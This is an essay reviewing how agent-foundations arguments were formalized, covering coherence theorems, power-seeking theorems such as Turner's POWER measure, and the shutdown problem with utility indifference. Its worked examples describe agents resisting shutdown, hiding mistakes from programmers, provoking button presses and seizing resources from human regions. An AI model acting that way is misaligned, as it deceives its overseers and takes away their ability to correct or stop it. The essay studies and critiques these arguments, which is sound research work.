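# Formalizing the arguments of agent foundations: what the mathematics confirmed, refuted and changed

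## What agent foundations tries to prove, and what it means to formalize an argument

Agent foundations is the part of AI alignment research that studies agents, goals, beliefs and decisions in the abstract. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, and most of it deals with how to train, test and monitor particular systems. Researchers in agent foundations instead ask what it would mean for any system, however built, to have a goal, to reason well with limited time, or to accept correction, and they try to answer with definitions and theorems. Many of the field's best-known claims began as informal arguments, which are made in ordinary language and whose key terms have no agreed mathematical definition. Some of these have been surprisingly hard to state mathematically, for reasons that are not obvious.

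### The 2014 agenda

The usual starting point is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It first appeared as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), but most people know it by its later title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The agenda starts from three challenges: how to create an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve it, since early designs will contain mistakes.

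Soares and Fallenstein use a genetic algorithm to illustrate why this work needs theorems rather than testing. The algorithm's task was to make an oscillator, but it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. For systems more capable than people, Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a "formal understanding", which means knowing precisely which problem the system should solve and precisely why this practical system should solve it. The problem can be stated before a design exists, although the explanation of why a particular design works must wait until then.

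Soares and Fallenstein compare the task with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution that lays out the tree of possible continuations and works backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the full tree, but practical chess programs rely on trees and backtracking. Soares and Fallenstein hope to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for chess. Chess was a more favourable case, however, because its rules and winning condition were exact before Shannon began, and nobody has comparably exact definitions of "agent" or "correction".

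The agenda covers six topics.

| Topic | What Soares and Fallenstein ask |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | What problem does a learner face when it is part of the world it is learning about? |
| Decision theory | What would happen if a deterministic program did something that it does not in fact do? |
| Logical uncertainty | How should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to settle? |
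| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor more intelligent than itself, whose actions it cannot work out in advance? |
| Error tolerance | How can an agent reason as if it were incomplete and perhaps dangerously flawed, and so accept correction? |
| Value specification | How can a system learn what its operators intend, and notice what their examples leave open? |

Soares and Fallenstein chose these problems partly because they thought it unsafe to leave them to AI systems. One can ask a machine for better approximations of ideal probabilistic reasoning. Before anyone had worked out probability theory, they argue, asking for "good ways to revise how confident you are" would have been much harder, because nobody could have said exactly what they were asking for.

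### Utilities, bets and trades

Most attempts at these problems borrow their mathematics from decision theory. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order record that ranking, but they reveal nothing about how much better one city is than another. To find that out, offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and ask what chance of Cardiff would make it exactly as good as Bangkok. Suppose the answer is 3/4. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok then sits at 3/4, which is the lottery's expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its prizes:

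EU = 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4.

The scale itself is arbitrary. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would describe the same traveller.

This procedure assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what it takes for that to be true. They used four axioms about preferences:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. Someone with no view on whether two more literate people are better than, worse than or exactly as good as two more people reaching sixty violates it.
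- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea violates it.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Crossing a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill means accepting a minute chance of death for a small gain.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. Someone who prefers apples to pears should also prefer an even chance of an apple or nothing to an even chance of a pear or nothing.

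An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Such an agent is called an expected utility maximizer. The theorem only describes its preferences, so the agent need not calculate anything.

It is disputed whether a rational agent must have that pattern. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires an opinion on every comparison. Independence has a famous counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version with a hundred tickets, many people take a certain $2,400 over a lottery in which 33 tickets are worth $2,500, 66 are worth $2,400 and one is worth nothing. If those 66 tickets become worthless under both options, many of the same people switch to the lottery with the $2,500 prize, though only the part common to both options has changed. No utility function fits both choices,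 yet the people who make them do not seem foolish.

The usual defence of such axioms is that anyone who breaks them is open to exploitation. For beliefs, this defence relies on a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the bettor considers individually fair but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't, so she would spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that such a set of bets exists whenever someone's betting odds violate the axioms of probability. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that odds obeying the axioms are safe, given suitable limits on the bets. These theorems are about odds, so a conclusion about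 rational belief needs the further premises that beliefs commit a person to bets and that exposure to a sure loss is a defect. Both premises are open to challenge, because the bettor can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who reversed every bet would give her a sure gain.

A money pump does the same for preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor who has been offered contract A and who prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. A dean charges $20 for each swap and leads the professor from A to C to B and back to A, $60 poorer. Gustafsson grants that a professor who foresaw the whole series would stop after the first swap, so he changes the order of the offers. The dean now begins by offering A for a fee. If the professor declines, the dean offers B, and after another refusal, C. A professor who refuses all three offers keeps A without paying. But at the last offer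 the professor would choose C over A, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and the professor would choose B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus the fee, and the professor pays if the fee is small enough. Gustafsson finds arguments of this type convincing for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. In AI alignment, arguments that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid being exploited are known as coherence arguments.

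A Markov decision process models choices that unfold over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. How the agent reached the current state doesn't affect what happens next. In a textbook example, a cart must balance a pole. The state consists of the pole's angle, the cart's position and how fast each is changing. The actions push the cart left or right, and the reward is 1 for every step that leaves the pole upright. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

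### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Formalizing an informal notion means replacing it with a defined mathematical object that people can prove theorems about. Having a computer check a proof is a separate activity that begins only once the definitions are in place. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of such replacements in 1950 and called them explications. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes a simple case, the definition of "planet" that astronomers adopted in 2006. The definition kept all the familiar planets except Pluto and gave a clear test for new discoveries.

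Carnap judged an explication by four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (it should allow people to state laws or prove theorems) and, other things being equal, simple. Similarity can give way to the other criteria, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful to them. No explication is therefore uniquely correct, according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap. Peter Strawson objected that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Carnap replied that the original problem often arises from the vague wording, and that in those cases nothing is lost when it disappears.

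Carnap's own work on "confirmation" supports him in at least one case. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is now probable, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, or that E has made H more probable, so that P(H | E) > P(H). A test result that raises the chance of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that everything confirms everything. Once Carnap separated the two meanings, some of the principles turned out to apply to one and some to the other, so the paradox disappeared.

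### Turing's analysis of computation

The best example of a successful formalization is probably Alan Turing's 1936 account of calculating by rote. Logicians already spoke of "effective" methods, meaning finitely many exact instructions that a person with paper and pencil can carry out in finitely many steps without insight or ingenuity, but the requirement of no insight was vague. Turing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) recounts, listed what a human clerk does when calculating. The clerk writes symbols from a finite stock in squares on paper, sees at most a fixed number of squares at once, shifts attention at most a fixed distance at a time, has finitely many states of mind, and changes at most one symbol per elementary step. He then argued that a very simple machine, now called a Turing machine, can imitate any clerk who works this way.

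Alonzo Church had independently proposed a definition that looked quite different from Turing's but picked out exactly the same functions. Kurt Gödel considered Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and changed his mind only after seeing Turing's, which gave a reason to believe that this was the right class of functions.

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann expected someone to find a mechanical procedure for deciding whether any formula of first-order logic is provable. Church and Turing each showed that no such procedure exists. A vague notion of "procedure" might have been enough to recognize one that worked, but ruling out every possible procedure required the new, precise concept.

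Turing's argument still rests on an informal judgement, because it derives the machine from a list of a clerk's abilities, and no theorem can show that the list is right. Gödel later questioned whether the clerk's states of mind must be finite in number. An earlier candidate definition of calculability, the "primitive recursive" functions of 1923, might have seemed to capture everything calculable until 1928, when Ackermann described a calculable function outside the class.

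### What can happen to a claim, and why it might resist

Formalizing an informal claim can confirm it, refute it, or change it into a different claim. Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that a clever bettor could profit from anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, and the Dutch book theorem confirms this, at least for betting odds. Church and Turing refuted the expectation of Hilbert and Ackermann. "E confirms H" changed when it was split in two. Strawson's complaint has some force when a claim changes like this, and a fair check is whether the people who made the original claim would accept the new one as theirs.

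A model may also leave the claim out. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction specifies exactly which environments a learner should consider possible (every computable one), how to weigh them (by simplicity) and how to score the learner (by its predictions). But Solomonoff's learner is outside its environment and receives one bit at a time, so the theory cannot express the question of how to learn about a world that contains the learner. Such omissions are easy to overlook because the mathematics is correct.

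Some arguments in agent foundations took years to formalize, and others still haven't been formalized. Three possible explanations are worth testing. The first is that the idea was clear to its authors but had not been explained well to readers. If so, a careful write-up should yield the mathematics without changing the idea.

The concepts themselves may have been confused. If so, competent people who try to define the same word should arrive at incompatible definitions, or find that their desiderata (the properties a good solution should intuitively have, listed before anyone has one) contradict one another. The short essay *Deconfusion* says roughly that the field's researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but have not managed to define them because they are still confused about how to think about the subject. Soares and Fallenstein admitted in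 2014 that it was not yet clear which properties were desirable, or which were possible, for probabilities assigned to mathematical statements.

The remaining possibility is that the idea was sound but the framework was wrong for it. If so, dropping a single assumption, such as the completeness axiom or the separation of the learner from the world, should remove the difficulty and leave the idea intact. Critics also dispute whether the field's method is sound, but one can test these explanations on particular arguments without settling that dispute. Impossibility theorems will be the hardest cases to classify. A proof that no agent can satisfy every desideratum on a list might mean that the desiderata conflict for any agent, or only that they conflict for expected utility maximizers. One can check by removing the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility and trying the proof again.

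## Two premises: capable agents maximize utility, and most goals favour power

Two informal arguments lie behind much of the worry about advanced AI. One is that a capable agent will act as an expected utility maximizer, because any other agent would waste things it wants. The other is that an agent with almost any goal will want to gain resources and keep running, because both help it achieve that goal. Together, they suggest that a capable AI system will resist shutdown unless its designers take great care. Researchers have formalized both arguments, but in each case they proved something weaker than the original claim.

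### Wasted money and utility functions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gives a well-known version of the coherence argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. The administrator can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, and $10,000 on hygiene training that saves a hundred. If he pays only for the transplant, he saves one person when he could have saved 103 and kept $890,000. If no change to his spending would save more lives for the same money or less, then (apart from complications with very large purchases) he is choosing as though he had set a single price on a life, even if he has no price in mind, and bought everything that saves lives for less than that price and nothing that costs more per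 life.

The same reasoning works for several goods at once. Alice has 8 apples and an orange. She trades the apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and an orange. However much she likes apples compared with oranges, she would have done better not to trade. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that some available alternative is better in at least one respect she cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky presents such cases as examples from a large family of coherence theorems, which together imply that an agent avoiding dominated strategies must act as if it multiplied utilities by probabilities. He admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he thinks people would be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a much more intelligent machine, so it would look coherent to them.

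In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems that people usually cite and found none with this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive expected utility from their four axioms without mentioning dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems involve a sure loss, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that rules nothing out. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

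Completeness is the important assumption here. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. She still has to choose when someone offers her one or the other, but choosing arbitrarily doesn't make her indifferent.

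An agent with such gaps could be exploited through a pair of swaps, but its preferences don't force it to make both. Suppose it prefers the egg to a slightly scratched egg, but has gaps between the album and each of the eggs. It may swap the egg for the album and then the album for the scratched egg, when it could have kept the good egg. Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule would keep the album after the first swap.

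Thornley also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, but the rule forbids X because X is worse than A, which the agent gave up earlier. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A, so an agent with foresight would not have given up A if that left it only Y. Without foresight, an agent can still get stuck with bad options, but Thornley blames that on its ignorance rather than its preferences. This also weakens the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

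In the discussion below Thornley's essay, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem of his own. Suppose that for each pair of possible worlds there is an amount an agent would pay to move from one to the other, and that no round trip can extract money from it. Then its preferences contain no cycle of three. Shah acknowledged that this set-up assumes completeness, and Thornley replied that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but not on whether anyone had made a serious error. Thornley's correction seems useful, because Yudkowsky's conclusion does depend on completeness and his readers could easily miss that. Thornley has since used preferential gaps in a proposed design for agents that accept shutdown.

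### When any behaviour maximizes something

Shah had made a different objection five years earlier. In Shah (2018), *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he grants that a capable agent will look like an expected utility maximizer and argues that this tells us almost nothing. Take any policy whatever. Let h be the history so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

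The policy collects 1 at every step, so it maximizes U. A robot that only twitches is therefore an expected utility maximizer. It has no goal in the ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit it, because it has nothing it wants to keep. The construction works because U ranks entire histories. A utility function that ranked only snapshots of the world would rule out some behaviour, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's would be limited in this way. He agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but argues that this follows from people's reasons for building machines, not from any theorem about utility.

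Katja Grace's reply for the research group AI Impacts, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), accepts that behaviour alone can't show that an agent is incoherent. A traveller who flies away and comes home has paid to end up where she started, but the airline has not exploited her if she wanted the trip. Grace argues that the pressure towards coherence acts on the preferences an agent already has. An agent that wants to save money has a reason to change if it notices that it keeps paying to end up where it started. That seems right for agents that have preferences about outcomes, but it gives the twitching robot no reason to acquire any.

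John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, repairs the argument by specifying in advance what the utility function depends on. In Wentworth (2024), *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an agent moves through a deterministic Markov decision process in which only the final state has value. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at each step, but its policy is never to move. An agent at X stays there when it could go to Y, which is optimal only if X is worth at least as much as Y. An agent at Y also stays put, so Y must be worth at least as much as X, and the two values must be equal. The same holds for every other pair, so the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good. Wentworth proves that a policy has this defect exactly when its inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

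The proof works backwards from the end, giving each earlier state the best final value the agent can reach from it. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a companion essay, Wentworth introduces the idea with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. Any answers the program stores are consistent with one another only if each is the sum of the two before it.

This rules out Shah's construction, which depended on rewarding the agent at every step. Wentworth notes that if earlier steps can carry rewards, any policy is again optimal for some choice of rewards. Coherence therefore constrains only agents that care mainly about distant outcomes. The theorem involves no uncertainty, and Wentworth says the proof would fail if part of the current state were hidden from the agent. It also doesn't produce probabilities, which were half of what Yudkowsky wanted.

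It also doesn't answer Thornley. An agent with preferential gaps between all the final states might well adopt a policy of never moving, since it has no reason to swap what it has for something it doesn't prefer. Wentworth's theorem implies that no interesting utility function fits that policy. Wentworth holds that coherence concerns revealed preferences, the ones an observer can infer from choices, whatever other attitudes the agent may have. On that definition the agent is incoherent, even though it never gives up anything for something worse. To conclude that capable agents maximize utility, one still has to assume that they care about distant outcomes and can rank all of them.

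### Why almost any goal might call for power

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is an early source for the second premise. Omohundro argued that AI systems would want to turn their goals into utility functions and would then protect those functions from modification. As Shah observes, Omohundro assumes at the start that an AI system has goals it tries to accomplish, so his argument can't establish that it will have them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim, now known as instrumental convergence, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things because those things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations.

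*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that this last step is a further inference, because power may be useful for most goals without most agents seeking it. David Thorstad, a philosopher, writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, one would also have to show that agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

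Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an early attempt at a proof in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). In Thorstad's reconstruction of their model, the universe consists of regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximize the sum of its utilities for each region. An agent that is indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking resources from it at a net gain, and if those resources would increase its utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes some. The same holds for a region the agent does care about, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference that the region's condition could make to its utility.

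In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy example, each region is a row of bits. Burning a 1 releases a unit of energy, which can turn a 0 into a 1 in any region. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but gives different regions different weights. Suppose a 1 has weight 1 in region G and 0.2 in region H, where the humans live. Burning a 1 in H to turn a 0 into a 1 in G then gains the agent 0.8, so it continues until H has no 1s left or G has no 0s left. They conclude that such an agent never leaves H alone, whatever its values. Thorstad replies that if H had the higher weight, the agent would move resources into H instead. Both are correct. In the model, a powerful optimizer will interfere, but whether that hurts people depends on weights that somebody has to supply.

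### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner and his co-authors tried to do without such weights. Instead of asking what an agent with particular goals would do, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose final version appeared in 2021, asked what would be optimal under most reward functions. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it, in a Markov decision process, by how well the agent could do on average:

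POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the current state, and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay. V\* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it acts optimally, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and E is an average over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

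For example, suppose an agent will finish in one of four end states and cares only about which one. Shutting down takes it to S, while staying on lets it choose between A, B and C. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the POWER of S is 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the POWER of the state in which the agent is still on is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. With another continuous distribution the POWER values could change, but staying on would still be optimal for 3/4 of reward functions.

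Nobody knows how the reward functions of future AI systems will be distributed, so Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument that avoids choosing a distribution. If S is best under some reward function, swapping the rewards of S and A gives a reward function under which A is best and the agent should stay on. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour staying on as favour shutting down. Swapping S with B or C as well makes the majority larger. For instance, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, of which 6 give S the highest reward and 18 give it to another state.

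The theorems define "most reward functions" by taking a reward function, or a distribution over reward functions, reassigning its rewards to states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting versions favour each action. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then under suitable conditions at least as many versions favour the action with more options as favour the other. For agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, Turner and colleagues show a tendency to avoid shutdown, provided that shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave and that the agent could settle in other states instead. In Pac-Man, most reward functions therefore favour steering away from a ghost that is about to end the game, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

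The result also applies to end states other than shutdown. In the four-state example, the agent avoids B for 3/4 of reward functions because B is one end state among four. The theorem implies that a robot won't usually settle forever at one particular spot in a room. Shutdown is special only because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that doesn't want to end up there must never enter. Keeping options open can also be harmless or even welcome. By the same reasoning, Turner and colleagues expect most optimal policies to avoid immediately breaking a vase.

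An action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal, so the theorems are not true by definition. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an environment in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. With independent uniform rewards, going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, against 2/3 for north-east. POWER is an average, so large gains under a few reward functions can raise it, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many reward functions favour it. The theorems need their symmetry conditions to exclude such cases.

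Formalizing the claim changed it considerably. Omohundro and Bostrom described what intelligent agents would do. Turner and colleagues prove a result about optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and they measure "most goals" by counting rearrangements of rewards. They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that some rearrangements may be likelier than others in practice. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will gather resources at everyone else's expense.

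In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*. A decision procedure is retargetable, roughly, if changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The four-state example shows why optimality matters so little. Suppose an agent picks at random among the end states whose reward exceeds some threshold, or among all four if none does. Averaged over reward functions, it still stays on 3/4 of the time, because of how the options are arranged and regardless of its intelligence. The same is true of any procedure that treats the end states alike except for their rewards.

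The argument is harder to extend to training. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced system, so that most settings would produce power-seeking policies. They call this "speculation". Thorstad agrees that it is speculation and thinks it needs its own argument.

### What the critics leave standing

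In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects mainly to counting rearrangements of the rewards. Suppose the designers of the four-state agent give S a bonus so large that shutting down is always best. Reassigning the rewards would put that bonus on each of the four end states equally often, so the agent would stay on in three cases out of four. But the agent the designers built always shuts down, because it acts on its own rewards and not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad therefore calls the rearrangements motivationally inert.

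The natural defence is that the designers were lucky, since a slightly different training process could have given the agent rearranged values. This assumes that mistakes in training shuffle values more or less at random. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would favour one of the three wrongs, but that is no evidence of what a fairly decent person will do.

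He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. With ten such states in the example, alongside A, B and C, the agent would enter Dreamland for 10/13 of reward functions. If the counting argument is a good guide to behaviour, designers can therefore make most agents harmless by adding enough states. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much the same and value them accordingly, the counting argument is a poor guide, and it doesn't matter that shutdown is only one state. Defenders of the theorems can reasonably say that agents trained on useful work would care about the world outside Dreamland, but this is an assumption about what the agents want, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one.

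None of this affects the theorems. Thorstad doesn't deny that power is useful for many goals, but he rejects the inference from there to agents that would disempower humanity. In particular, he doubts that a system capable of disempowering humanity would understand so little about the reasons not to, or care so little about them. In support, he reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner. That is weak evidence, because a system's answer in conversation may not match what it does when pursuing a goal.

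J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a separate formal study, confirms part of what Omohundro expected, including goal preservation. As Thorstad summarizes the results, if one assumes very little about an agent's designers, the agent will tend to preserve its options and its current goals, and to leave less of the future to chance. The results don't extend to power over people. Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

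Christian Tarsney, using a more abstract decision-theoretic model, is somewhat more sympathetic. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But the claim may not help much with prediction, because one often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A large fortune and a well-equipped laboratory, for instance, each allow things that the other doesn't. Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If an option would let an agent bring about any outcome, no other option could serve its goal better, whatever the goal is.

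## The shutdown button: from five intuitions to six theorems

If a capable agent has reasons to keep running, its designers would like to remove those reasons without making the agent useless. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to do this for the simplest kind of correction, an off switch. They listed five properties that a solution should have, built a small model, and proved six theorems about ways of combining a normal goal with a goal of shutting down. None of their proposals had all five properties. Later researchers removed one of the obstacles identified in the paper, but another turned out to be a conflict between two of the five properties.

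### An agent that knows it may be flawed

Corrigibility is the disposition to accept or assist correction by one's makers, and for Soares and colleagues it included more than obeying a shutdown button. A corrigible agent would tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it would not deceive or manipulate them. It would tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell someone about them. It would also remain correctable as it rewrote its own code or built other agents. Soares and colleagues ideally wanted a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", but admitted they were not close to formalizing this.

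They rejected two shortcuts. One is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, in the hope that it will listen to people. Suppose the programmers tell an agent to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, and assume they can always stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about how to satisfy people, but not about whether the programmers gave it the right instruction.

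The other shortcut is to add penalties for actions such as deception and blocking the button. An agent that would still gain by misleading its programmers then has a reason to search for methods that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted instead an agent with no reason to resist.

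### The model and the five desiderata

In the model, the agent first takes an action a₁. Then the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent makes an observation o, which includes whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes an action a₂. It knows how likely each observation is after each first action, and it chooses both actions to maximize the expected value of a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂).

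The programmers start with two utility functions. N describes the agent's normal task and may contain mistakes. S rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine them into a single U that satisfies five desiderata:

1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
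4. U gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes N.

The model takes S as given, an assumption Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its machinery at once. If it had to take the building down first, part of the agent would need to keep running for days.

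### Too small a reward, and too large a one

The obvious way to combine the two is to use N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. If S gives the agent c for shutting down and less for anything else, the agent shuts down after a press. Its behaviour before a press depends on c.

Suppose honest work is worth 10 to the agent if it stays on, and the programmers press the button half the time. At a cost of 1, the agent can hide its mistakes, so that they press it only 10% of the time. The two options are worth

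honest work: 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · c

hiding mistakes: 0.9 · 9 + 0.1 · c.

Hiding mistakes is better than honest work whenever c is below 7.75. Suppose the agent can also, at a cost of 1, behave so alarmingly that the programmers press the button 90% of the time. Doing so is worth 0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · c, which is better than honest work whenever c is above 10.25.

Theorems 1 and 2 generalize these calculations. For any costly action that makes a press less likely, the agent prefers that action to working normally if c is low enough, and the same is true of any costly action that makes a press more likely if c is high enough. Too large a reward may be especially dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm so that someone else will press it.

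Setting c to 10, the most the agent could get from normal work, removes both incentives in this example. But the less utility the agent loses by manipulation, the more precise c has to be. If hiding mistakes and causing alarm each reduce its utility by 0.1 instead of 1, only values between 9.775 and 10.025 deter both. A fixed c also won't stay right for long. If the agent wins a lottery, it can achieve more by staying on and so has a reason to protect itself, while after a setback it would rather have the shutdown reward.

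### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong, one of the coauthors, had already proposed a way to make such adjustments automatically. He imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of treachery. A clever system would seize the detonator before doing anything suspicious, but it would have no reason to do so if it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on. The designers could arrange this even if the rest of its utility function were far too complicated for them to understand.

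The version in the 2015 paper adds a correction term f(a₁) to S. If nobody presses the button, U equals N. If somebody does, U equals S + f(a₁). The correction must make the agent expect the same utility in both cases:

E[N | no press; a₁] = E[S | press; a₁] + f(a₁).

Rearranging gives

f(a₁) = E[N | no press; a₁] − E[S | press; a₁].

The first term gives the agent what it would expect from its normal work if nobody pressed the button, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second subtracts what it expects to get from S, so it has no reason to cause one. These expectations depend on the agent's final action, which depends on U, which contains f. The definition still isn't circular, because f(a₁) adds the same amount to the value of every possible final action and so can't affect which one is best.

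For the same reason, an agent that has observed a press behaves exactly as S requires. This is Theorem 3, and it satisfies the first desideratum. Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Since the agent expects E[N | no press; a₁] whether or not somebody presses the button, its overall expectation is

E[U; a₁] = E[N | no press; a₁],

and the probability of a press drops out. In the earlier example, honest work is now worth 10, while hiding mistakes and causing alarm are each worth 9. The agent won't pay anything to make a press more or less likely.

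Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. Before the agent knows whether the button will be pressed, it acts exactly like an N-maximizer that believes the button won't be pressed. If the button isn't pressed, the agent continues to maximize N. This appears to satisfy the fifth desideratum, and one might expect Theorem 4 to satisfy the second and third.

### The coin and the arm

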